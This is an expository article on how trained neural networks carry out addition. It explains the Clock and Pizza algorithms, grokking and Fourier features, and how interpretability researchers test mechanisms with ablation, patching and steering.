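# How "doing addition" split into several mechanisms inside trained neural networks

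## What it means to ask how a network adds

Addition is a standard test subject in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside trained neural networks. These networks learn to add without anyone programming or choosing the procedure. Developers show a network sums with their answers, and an automatic training process adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are right. Researchers then have to work out the procedure from the weights and from the activations, the values inside the network as it runs. They have done this for small networks that only do arithmetic and for large language models that learned arithmetic along with everything else, and they have found more than one procedure.

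### Ordinary and modular addition

When people ask a language model to add, they usually mean ordinary addition, such as 36 + 59 = 95. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus, which researchers usually write as p. On a 12-hour clock, the modulus is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, or 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12).

Researchers began with modular addition largely because it is small and closed. The answer is always one of the same p numbers, so every possible sum fits into a table of p rows and p columns, whereas the table for ordinary addition is infinite. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on part of such a table and tested whether they could fill in the rest, a task the paper compares to a Sudoku. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the networks could not use decimal notation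 and could learn how the symbols relate only from the sums. An experiment of this size runs quickly on a single graphics processor.

Modular addition also permits unusually complete testing. With a modulus of 113 there are 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on all the rest. A network that had only memorised its training sums would fail that test. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) gives another reason for choosing the task, that researchers already have a good idea of what a good solution should look like. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) called models trained on the task a "classic testbed" for the field.

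Small networks trained on modular addition are convenient to study, but they differ from language models. A language model processes numbers as written text, also has to handle grammar, geography and much else, and is given sums that do not wrap around as they do in modular addition. A finding about modular addition in a small network therefore needs separate evidence before anyone can assert it of ordinary addition in a large one.

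### The parts of a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives its input as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In the small networks each number is one token, while a language model may receive a number as one token or several. For each token in the vocabulary, the network learns a list of numbers, or vector, called the token's embedding. In Nanda and colleagues' network, each number's embedding has 128 entries, which are random at the start of training.

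Each position in the input then has its own running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the embedding, and every later component reads the current values, computes something from them and adds its result to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, express this as a sum:

state after layer n = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

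Attention moves information between positions. In a sum such as "a b =", the network has to produce its answer at the "=" sign, and the values of a and b reach that position only through attention. Each attention head (a layer usually has several) calculates a weight for every position it can draw on, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting value, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the small networks, this function is usually a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to one, and the layer could only compute weighted sums of its inputs.

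The last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each possible output. The network's answer is the output with the highest logit. For addition modulo 113, there are 113 logits.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers can divide each logit into contributions from individual components because the final vector is a sum. This also means that one network can use several procedures, since two groups of components can each add to the right answer's score without either depending on the other.

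### Numbers as points on circles

An embedding of 128 entries could in principle represent a number in almost any way. What researchers have repeatedly found in networks trained on modular addition is circles. Some pair of directions within the embedding holds two coordinates, and across all the numbers from 0 to p − 1 those coordinates trace out a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, write the position of a number t as

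(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p))

where k is a whole number, the frequency. It gives the number of full turns round the circle that one makes in counting from 0 up to p. In degrees, each step from one number to the next is a turn of 360 × k/p.

Take the number 8 with a modulus of 12, measuring angles anticlockwise from the right-hand end of the horizontal axis:

| Frequency k | Turn per step | Angle of 8 | Point for 8 | Other numbers at that point |
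|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 240° | (−0.50, −0.87) | none |
| 5 | 150° | 1,200°, i.e. 120° | (−0.50, 0.87) | none |
| 3 | 90° | 720°, i.e. 0° | (1, 0) | 0 and 4 |

At frequency 1, the numbers are in the same order as on a clock face. Frequency 5 also gives each number its own place but shuffles the order, so that 8 and 9 are nearly opposite each other. At frequency 3, the twelve numbers share four places, so from the position of 8 you can tell only that the number is divisible by 4. This sharing never happens with a prime modulus such as 113, which is one reason the early experiments are easier to interpret. A network can hold several circles at once, each with its own frequency, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the small transformer's addition as the same operation performed on all of them in parallel.

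A Fourier feature is a part of a representation that varies as a sine or cosine of the number represented. Its period, p/k in the formula above, is the distance after which its values repeat. Fourier features do not require a modulus. In an ordinary sum, a feature with period 10 can represent the last digit of a number, because it takes the same value for 6, 36 and 96.

Any list of p values can be written as a sum of sines and cosines with enough frequencies, so we learn nothing about a network from the fact that such a description exists. But in Nanda and colleagues' network, only 6 of the 56 distinct frequencies had appreciable strength in the embedding. This sparsity would be a strange accident if the network were not using those frequencies for something. It does not show what the network then does with the points that the sines and cosines define. The network may add their angles, as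 in the Clock algorithm.

### Testing what a part does

A common first check for whether a layer holds the sum a + b is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the sum from that layer's activations. If the probe does well, the activations contain enough information to determine the sum. But as Barez and colleagues explain, this doesn't show that the network uses that information, since later layers may ignore it. A powerful probe may also be computing the property itself. This is a particular concern with addition, because a capable probe can compute the sum from activations that only hold a and b separately.

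Reading off Fourier components has a similar weakness. The embedding that Nanda and colleagues examined had six frequencies, but only five seemed to play a significant part later in the network, so someone who looked only at the embedding would have counted one too many.

Interventions give stronger evidence because they change something. The researcher alters an activation while the network runs, lets the rest of the computation proceed and records the effect on the output:

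effect = M(normal run) − M(altered run)

Here M measures performance, often as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Studies of addition repeatedly use three kinds of intervention.

Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that ablating the key frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while ablating the other 95 per cent of frequencies improved it slightly. These results support a causal claim, which the circles alone do not. However, Ferrando and colleagues caution that zeroing can push a network into states that never arise in normal use, in which case the damage may come more from the unusual state than from the loss of the part.

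Patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. For example, a researcher can run a network on 3 + 4 modulo 12, store an activation, and insert it at the same place while running the network on 8 + 4. If the answer changes from 0 to 7, that activation carried the first number in a form that later layers use. If the answer stays at 0, the network may carry the first number in a different activation, or in several.

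Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream at a chosen strength. A researcher who believes that some direction in a language model represents "the sum ends in 5" can add that direction during a different sum and see whether the last digit changes. If it does, that is evidence of causal influence, but Barez and colleagues warn that the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through pathways the network does not normally use for that task.

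Redundancy complicates all of these tests. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of personas in language models, prefers steering to ablation because, when several features carry the same information, deleting one leaves the others in place and makes its role look smaller than it is. Ferrando and colleagues add that later components can compensate for the damage an intervention does. If a network has two ways of reaching a sum, removing one may leave every answer correct, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the removed part did nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore asks for four results before anyone claims to have found a mechanism: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to examples not used in the search.

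Even good results tend to be partial. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers' reconstructions typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The remainder could be noise, special cases, or a second mechanism that nobody has looked for.

### From "addition" to a mechanism

Philosophers of science have a vocabulary for this kind of inquiry, which Rabiza applies to neural networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). Researchers first describe the phenomenon to be explained, then look for the mechanism responsible: the parts, what each of them does, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. For the small networks, the phenomenon is the ability to add correctly modulo p, and the parts include neurons, attention heads and Fourier features.

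Researchers identify a mechanism by the phenomenon it produces, so if they define the phenomenon badly, they will look for the wrong thing. If "addition" covers two different capacities, a search for the mechanism of addition may fail or find only one of the mechanisms. The remedy is to treat the capacities as separate phenomena, which philosophers call splitting. They call the opposite, treating several supposed phenomena as one, lumping.

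Defining the phenomenon takes care, even for a table of sums. Power and colleagues point out that addition modulo p − 1 and multiplication modulo p, leaving out zero, are the same task for a network given only arbitrary symbols. For example, modulo 5, the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3. To multiply 2 by 4, one can add their exponents, 1 + 2 = 3, and look up 2³, which is 3. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 2 × 4 = 8 ≡ 3 (mod 5). The multiplication table modulo 5, without zero, is therefore the addition table modulo 4 with the symbols renamed.

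The mathematical basis used to describe a network can make its algorithm look different when it isn't. Earlier researchers had found that transformers trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies, while those trained on addition seemed to use only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this contrast to the basis those researchers chose. The apparent difference in algorithm disappears when the numbers are ordered by their exponents (discrete logarithms) instead of in their usual order.

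A mechanism can also be described at more than one level. The algorithm is the abstract procedure, and the circuit is the particular set of neurons, heads or features that carries it out. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with breadth-first search, which explores a web of links by visiting everything one link away, then everything two links away, and so on. Programmers can store the items waiting to be visited in different ways and produce very different machine code, but they have all written breadth-first search. Two networks may likewise use different circuits to carry out the same algorithm. The analyst partly decides how much detail belongs to the algorithm, and much of the disagreement about addition depends on that decision.

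Two networks that have mastered addition give the same answers, but what researchers find inside them can vary in four ways. First, it can vary between training runs. Zhong and colleagues trained networks on the same set of sums and got qualitatively different algorithms after small changes to the settings and starting weights. Second, it can vary within a single network, since the same team found networks that run several imperfect copies of an algorithm side by side. Third, it may vary between tasks. A language model might use one method to add two-digit numbers and another to count six months forward from August, or it might use the same parts for both. Fourth, it can vary with how researchers describe the network. McCracken and colleagues argue that the procedures other researchers had reported as distinct are all versions of a single algorithm.

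## A small transformer that adds by rotating angles

Much of the later research on how networks add builds on a network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in 2023. It was a simple transformer with a single layer of four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Each input was three tokens, "a b =", and the network had to give a + b modulo 113. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, about 3,830 sums, for 40,000 epochs, or full passes through those sums.

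### From memorising to generalising

The researchers chose this task because the network learns it in a puzzling way. Early in training, it gets every training sum right but does badly on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy hardly changes for thousands of epochs. Then, at around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on unseen sums climbs to nearly 100 per cent.

Power and colleagues had discovered this delayed jump and named it grokking. In their best-known example, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all the training examples right in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the rest.

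Grokking implies that a network can give the same right answer to a training sum either by retrieving it from memory or by computing it. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what changed inside the network during the long plateau, so they first had to work out what the finished network was doing.

### The Clock algorithm step by step

Nanda and colleagues found the procedure and called it Fourier multiplication. Later papers often use Zhong and colleagues' name for it, the Clock algorithm. The easiest example to follow is 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock at frequency 1.

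First, the embedding places both numbers on the circle. The point for a is (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p. On the clock, 8 is at 240 degrees, or (−0.50, −0.87), and 6 is at 180 degrees, or (−1, 0).

Next, the attention and MLP layers combine the two points into a third whose angle is the sum of the two angles. The network has only coordinates to work with, and the rule for adding angles by their coordinates is the pair of angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

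cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 8 + 6, the first line gives (−0.50)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.50, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.50)(0) = 0.87. The point (0.50, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, the position of 2. In angles, 240 + 180 = 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees. The algorithm needs no separate step for taking the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the same place.

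Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c by how close it is to that point:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The last weight matrices can store cos(wc) and sin(wc) because these values do not depend on the input. The score is then a weighted sum of the two coordinates from the previous step. On the clock, the score is cos 0° = 1 for 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, on the opposite side.

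The angle-addition identities require the network to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, but a network mostly adds. Attention is one way to multiply, because a head scales the information it moves by a weight that depends on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that in two of the four heads, both the weight and the information varied mainly at one frequency, which gives products of the required kind. The other two heads mostly amplified the embeddings.

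The MLP can supply products too. If a neuron receives the sum x + y and squares it, the result x² + 2xy + y² contains the product xy. A ReLU has a component that behaves like squaring. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, using a simpler network without attention, trained on addition modulo 23. After training, they replaced its ReLU with squaring, and the network still got every sum right. With cubing instead, which yields no xy term, accuracy fell to about 4 per cent.

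### Why one frequency is not enough

With a prime modulus, the right answer gets the highest score even from a single frequency, because no other number shares its place on the circle. But it wins by very little. Suppose the modulus is 59 and the network uses frequencies 3, 17 and 44. The score of a candidate depends only on how far it is from the right answer, in either direction:

| Candidate | Frequency 3 | Frequency 17 | Frequency 44 | Total |
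|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 away | 0.949 | −0.237 | −0.027 | 0.685 |
| 4 away | 0.289 | 0.575 | 0.994 | 1.858 |
| 20 away | 0.994 | 0.080 | 0.862 | 1.936 |

At frequency 3, the right answer scores 1, the next number scores 0.949, and the number 20 away scores 0.994, because 20 steps make one full turn plus a 59th of another. A different single frequency would not help. Each one puts the numbers on the same 59 evenly spaced points in a different order, so two wrong answers are always a 59th of a turn from the right one. With all three frequencies, no wrong answer scores high at every frequency, and the highest total for a wrong answer is about 1.94, compared with 3 for the right one.

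The margin matters because the network converts logits into probabilities, and the ratio of two answers' probabilities depends on the difference between their logits. For the right answer to be 100 times as probable as the most probable wrong answer, its logit must be about 4.6 higher. Reaching that difference with frequency 3 alone would require amplifying it by a factor of about 800, while the three frequencies together need a factor of only about 4.3. Strong amplification requires large weights, which the training procedure penalised.

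Nanda and colleagues give a similar example from their own network. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer that is off by 16 scores well at both frequencies but badly at frequency 52.

### The evidence in the trained network

The network's five key frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it used the Clock algorithm, its last step should use only ten quantities from the MLP, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The researchers found that this was very nearly true. When they approximated the matrix that maps MLP activations to logits using ten directions, the remainder was less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size.

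They then checked what the MLP supplied along those directions. The direction for the cosine at frequency 14, for example, carried

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The identity requires two products of equal size and opposite sign, and the measured coefficients differed in size by about 2 per cent. In each of the ten directions, a single term in a + b explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation. The fit varied more among individual neurons. Products and simple waves at one frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in 433 of the 512, and less in the other 79.

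For the logits as a whole, the researchers fitted the formula

logit of c ≈ Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

with one coefficient αₖ for each key frequency. It explained 95 per cent of the variation. When they put the formula's output in place of the real logits, the network's loss on unseen sums improved, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Loss is a penalty that approaches zero as the network gives the right answer all of the probability, so both figures describe a nearly perfect network, and the improvement is of little practical importance. Its significance is that the missing 5 per cent was not helping.

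Removing even one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Deleting only the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 that a network would get by guessing evenly among 113 answers.

Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, passed the same tests with three or four key frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Nanda and colleagues regarded these as instances of one algorithm with different settings. They thought the same of two-layer transformers and of networks trained with other moduli, and concluded that every network that generalised after training with weight decay used "some variation" of the algorithm. However, in a network trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, the formula explained only 64 per cent of the variation in the logits.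 The conclusion also did not rule out the Pizza algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues described later that year.

### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them in copies saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while accuracy appears constant.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It shows how good the Clock part of the network has become, even if memorised answers still interfere with it. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so this deletion leaves them mostly intact. A rise in excluded loss therefore means that the network has begun to rely on the Clock for sums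 it had already memorised.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | still high | rises | begins to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

The mechanism was therefore largely in place before performance on new sums jumped. The jump came in the cleanup phase, when the network lost the memorised answers that had been interfering with its output on those sums.

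Nanda and colleagues attribute both later phases to weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks every weight towards zero. The rule favours the Clock circuit because it can solve all the sums with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint. Power and colleagues' division example did, but over far more steps, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that instabilities in such runs may have a similar effect to weight decay. Networks can also learn the algorithm without a plateau. Those trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs generalised at once, and the analysis found the same kind of circuit in them.

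In 2023 the researchers saw this work as a proof of concept. Some abilities of AI systems appear abruptly as the systems get larger or train longer, but in this case someone who understood the mechanism could follow its growth before the ability appeared. The researchers acknowledged that the work had taken a great deal of manual effort on one small task, and that they could not have predicted when the jump would come. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. They also point out that such measures usually come from analysing a finished mechanism and are then applied to earlier stages, so they are of little use to someone who does not yet know what the network will learn.

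### Causal tests in 2026

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, repeated the main ablations on a larger scale. They trained 20 transformers of the same size on addition modulo 113, each in two artificial languages with separate symbols for the same numbers. In each network they identified the five frequencies at which the MLP's activations varied most strongly with a + b. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when they kept only the components at those frequencies and the average activation, and fell by an average of 99 percentage points when they removed only those components.

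These networks clearly depend on a few waves in a + b. But the test covers only the waves, so a network could pass it even if it produced them without using the angle-addition identities.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested whether it matters which frequencies are deleted, by comparing the strongest frequencies with randomly chosen ones in networks trained on addition modulo 31 under two learning rules. Keeping the strongest frequencies preserved more accuracy than keeping the same number at random, and removing them reduced accuracy more. Both results held in every run and for every number of frequencies from 2 to 14.

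Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, used causal tests to study the jump from memorising to generalising. For each of 12 two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 47, Yang took the last saved copy that had only memorised and the first that generalised reliably, and removed the same Fourier components from the first attention layer of both. The removal did 2.8 bits more damage per unseen sum after the jump than before it, and 1.1 bits more per training sum. For scale, the gap between guessing evenly among the 47 possible answers and being certain of the right one is about 5.6 bits. The networks had come to depend on these components for both kinds of sum, but more for the unseen ones.

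Yang also found evidence against the idea that a network memorises in its MLP layers and generalises when attention takes over. Attention already contributed more than the MLPs to the training sums at the memorisation stage, and the embeddings, attention and MLPs all became more useful for unseen sums across the jump. Yang concludes that grokking in these networks changes how an existing circuit represents numbers, rather than moving the computation from one module to another.

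This trigonometry also appears outside ordinary transformers. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained an image generator on pictures of the letters A to W, which stood for the numbers 0 to 22. Given two letters, it had to draw the letter for their sum. When each letter had one fixed picture, they found four main frequencies and the same products that the angle-addition identities require.

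Not all networks that learn modular addition arrange their digits on a circle. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) studied a transformer with fewer than 12,000 parameters and 16-entry embeddings, trained first on ordinary text and then on arithmetic with moduli up to 10. It generalised without the circle. Such small moduli leave few sums to learn, so this case may not tell us much about larger tables, but it does show that researchers cannot infer the circle from grokking alone.

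### When the algorithm first appears

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the circuit starts to form when memorisation ends. More recent work finds traces of it earlier. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer and no attention on addition modulo 97, and saved each one when it first reached 99 per cent accuracy on its training sums. Accuracy on unseen sums was then zero.

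Each neuron in such a network has one set of weights for a, another for b and a third for the possible answers. Plotted against the numbers from 0 to 96, each set tends to form a rough wave with a frequency and a phase (the point in its cycle where the wave starts). In a network that adds correctly, the phase of the answer wave is the sum of the phases of the two input waves. Swaroop took the strongest frequency and the three phases from every neuron, discarded everything else and used those values to build a new network from perfect waves. The new network got an average of 85 per cent of the unseen sums right over 15 runs. A network built the same way from random weights got about 1 per cent right.

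So the weights already contained most of the information needed to add when the network could only recall memorized answers. However, Swaroop supplied part of the rebuilt network. The reconstruction imposed clean wave shapes and gave every neuron equal strength, and it did markedly worse on these early networks when it kept the strengths and offsets they had learned. This makes the finding compatible with that of Nanda and colleagues, whose excluded loss measures whether the network uses its key frequencies. Frequencies and phases can be recovered from the weights before they have much effect on the answers, just as a probe can detect a sum that later layers ignore.

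*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) also reports an early start. Over five runs, its measure of how closely a network's representations match Fourier patterns rose from 0.115 to about 0.25 in roughly the first 200 steps, while the network was still memorising. Most of the remaining growth came before the jump, which occurred at step 14,260 on average.

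Why training produces sines and cosines is less settled. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training does not have to discover Fourier features just because they can represent modular addition. Work by He and colleagues on simpler networks offers a partial explanation. Before training, a neuron's random weights are a mixture of every frequency. All the frequencies grow during training, but one grows faster if it starts out strong and if its phases in the input and output weights are already close to the alignment that addition needs. The fastest-growing frequency comes to dominate, and in networks that grok, weight decay then removes the rest.

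He and colleagues proved this for networks that square their inputs and start from small weights, so it may not fully apply to the transformer. If it does, the five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on the same kind of sums settled on different frequencies because each network's random starting weights already favoured some frequencies over others.

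## The same task learned as a Clock or as a Pizza

The Clock algorithm requires a network to multiply the coordinates of one number by the coordinates of the other. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, attention supplied some of those products. To see what a network learns when attention cannot multiply, Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Model B was an ordinary transformer, much like Nanda and colleagues'. In Model A, they fixed every attention weight at the same value, so the attention layer could only add information from the two input positions.

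Both networks had embeddings of 128 entries, four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons, and were trained for 20,000 epochs on 80 per cent of the 3,481 possible sums. Both learned to add correctly, and both placed the numbers on circles in their embeddings. But when Zhong and colleagues examined how the networks got from the embeddings to the answers, they found that the two used different algorithms. They named Model A's the Pizza algorithm.

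### Reading a sum from a midpoint

The Pizza algorithm starts with the same circle as the Clock. The next step is to average the two points, which requires only addition. The average is the midpoint of the straight line between them, somewhere inside the circle, and its position is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

where w = 2πk/p, as before. The pair in brackets is a point on the circle at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front depends only on the difference between a and b, and its size is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

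In the earlier example of 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock, the two points are at 240 and 180 degrees. Their midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which is at 210 degrees and 0.866 from the centre. Doubling 210 degrees gives 420 degrees, the same angle the Clock gets by adding 240 and 180. This is equivalent to 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2.

The doubling is necessary because different pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. For example, 2 + 0 also equals 2, but the midpoint of 2 and 0 is at 30 degrees, directly opposite the midpoint of 8 and 6. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the line through the centre at 30 and 210 degrees, and doubling either angle gives 60 degrees. Each of the twelve sums has its own line, 15 degrees from the next. The points closest to each line form two thin, opposite slices, which give the algorithm its name.

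The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle whatever their sum. For example, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums (8, 10 and 0) but the same midpoint. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the most nearly opposite pairs have midpoints only 0.027 from the centre, where a little noise can move them into the wrong slice.

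### Doubling the angle

A ReLU layer can double the midpoint's angle approximately. Two neurons that receive the same value with opposite signs can produce its absolute value, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. And for any angle t,

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides are equal at 0, 45 and 90 degrees and never differ by more than about 0.17. So if the midpoint is at angle t, the size of its horizontal coordinate minus the size of its vertical coordinate is roughly the horizontal coordinate of a point at angle 2t. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the vertical coordinate. For 8 + 6, the two coordinates are 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32 and 0.61, which put the point at about 63 degrees. The nearest number on the clock is 2, at 60 degrees.

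Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c by how well it matches this point. The resulting logits are close to the Clock's, with one extra factor:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The right answer still gets the highest score, but its lead over the others shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle.

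Trained networks use many more absolute values than the four in this example. In a similar network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons serving a single circle, and their combined output was a nearly pure wave at twice the midpoint's angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains why more neurons help. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction and supports answers at twice that angle. If the neurons' directions are spread evenly around the circle, the sum of their contributions approximates an integral, as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. The integral is exactly proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), so the errors of the individual neurons largely cancel. In the main network the paper analysed, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent. He and colleagues found the same doubling in their simpler networks, where each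 neuron's output phase was twice its input phase.

### Evidence from the two networks

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to tell the algorithms apart. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares the influence of the two inputs. For a given a, b and candidate answer c, the researchers calculated which small change to the embedding of a would raise the logit of c fastest, and did the same for b. Each calculation gives a direction, called a gradient. They took the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and averaged it over 100 random combinations of a, b and c:

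gradient symmetricity = average of cos(angle between ∂Q/∂Eₐ and ∂Q/∂E_b)

Here Q is the logit of c, and Eₐ and E_b are the two embeddings. In a Pizza, the logits depend only on the midpoint, so moving either point has the same effect and the measure is 1. In a Clock, the effect of moving a depends on where b is. For a perfect Clock with one circle, the cosine is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37 per cent and Model B 33.36 per cent. Model B is clearly not a Pizza, but its score is also well above the zero expected of a perfect Clock.

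Distance irrelevance is based on the outputs. The researchers took the logit of the right answer for every pair of inputs and grouped the pairs by their difference, a − b. They then compared the spread of the logits within these groups with the spread overall:

distance irrelevance = average standard deviation within groups ÷ standard deviation over all pairs

The measure is 0 when the difference between the inputs completely determines the logit, as in a perfect Pizza, because there is then no spread within a group. It is close to 1 when the difference does not affect the logit. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85. Zhong and colleagues consider scores below 0.4 typical of a Pizza and higher scores typical of a Clock.

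When the two measures disagree, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to identify a Pizza and gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock. They emphasize distance because any weighted sum of the sines and cosines of two angles x and y that treats both angles alike must contain the factor cos((x − y)/2). Model A's MLP receives only such sums. It can multiply its inputs, but it has no separate access to a and b, so the distance between them affects whatever it computes. "Pizza" therefore names a pattern in the logits that many different circuits could produce.

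The researchers also intervened on the networks by removing all but one circle from the embeddings. To do this, they kept only two principal components, which are the directions in which the embeddings vary most. They then compared all the logits of the altered Model A with the two formulas:

| Circle kept | Variation explained by the Pizza formula | Variation explained by the Clock formula |
|---|---|---|
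| Frequency 17 | 99.18% | 75.41% |
| Frequency 3 | 99.18% | 75.62% |
| Frequency 44 | 99.28% | 75.38% |

The Clock and Pizza formulas overlap so much that the Clock formula would explain about 80 per cent of the variation even in a perfect Pizza. Its 75 per cent for Model A is therefore no sign that the model was part Clock.

After the same intervention, however, Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs, as expected of a Clock. But its logits varied with the sum a + b, which the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the final scoring step is imprecise when only one circle remains.

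### Several pizzas in one network

With only one circle, Model A got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the inputs. These are the nearly opposite pairs. Which pairs are nearly opposite depends on the frequency, so a network can cover the weak spots of one circle with another. The strength of each circle's signal, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, is as follows for a few differences:

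| Difference between a and b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

For two numbers that differ by 2, the circle with frequency 44 is almost useless, but the one with frequency 3 works nearly at full strength. For some other differences, the reverse is true. A Clock also benefits from having several frequencies, but none of its circles become nearly useless at particular differences.

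Zhong and colleagues kept only the first six principal components of Model A, which they describe as three circles, and its accuracy was 91.4 per cent. Elsewhere they give 99.7 per cent for the three main circles, without explaining the difference. By either figure, three imperfect copies of the algorithm together were far more accurate than one alone. Model B got every sum right with its first six components.

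Model A's embeddings also contained three weaker circles, which the researchers call accompanying pizzas. Each has twice the frequency of one of the main circles, so that numbers on opposite sides of the main circle are close together on the accompanying one. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other at frequency 1, but at frequency 2 they are both at 60 degrees, and so is their midpoint. If the network reverses the direction of that midpoint, the result is 240 degrees, the position of 8, which is the right answer. The formula for an accompanying pizza's logits is

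−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w still refers to the main circle. It explained about 97 per cent of the variation in Model A's logits when the researchers kept only an accompanying circle. For numbers that are close together on the main circle, the accompanying pizza votes against the right answer, but the main pizza is strong enough there to outvote it.

These extra circles contributed little to the finished Model A. On their own, they gave 16.7 per cent accuracy, and removing them reduced accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent. They may matter more early in training. In a network with constant attention that had trained for 600 epochs, removing one such circle reduced accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that accompanying pizzas form early to make up for the weaknesses of the main pizzas, and that weight decay later shrinks them.

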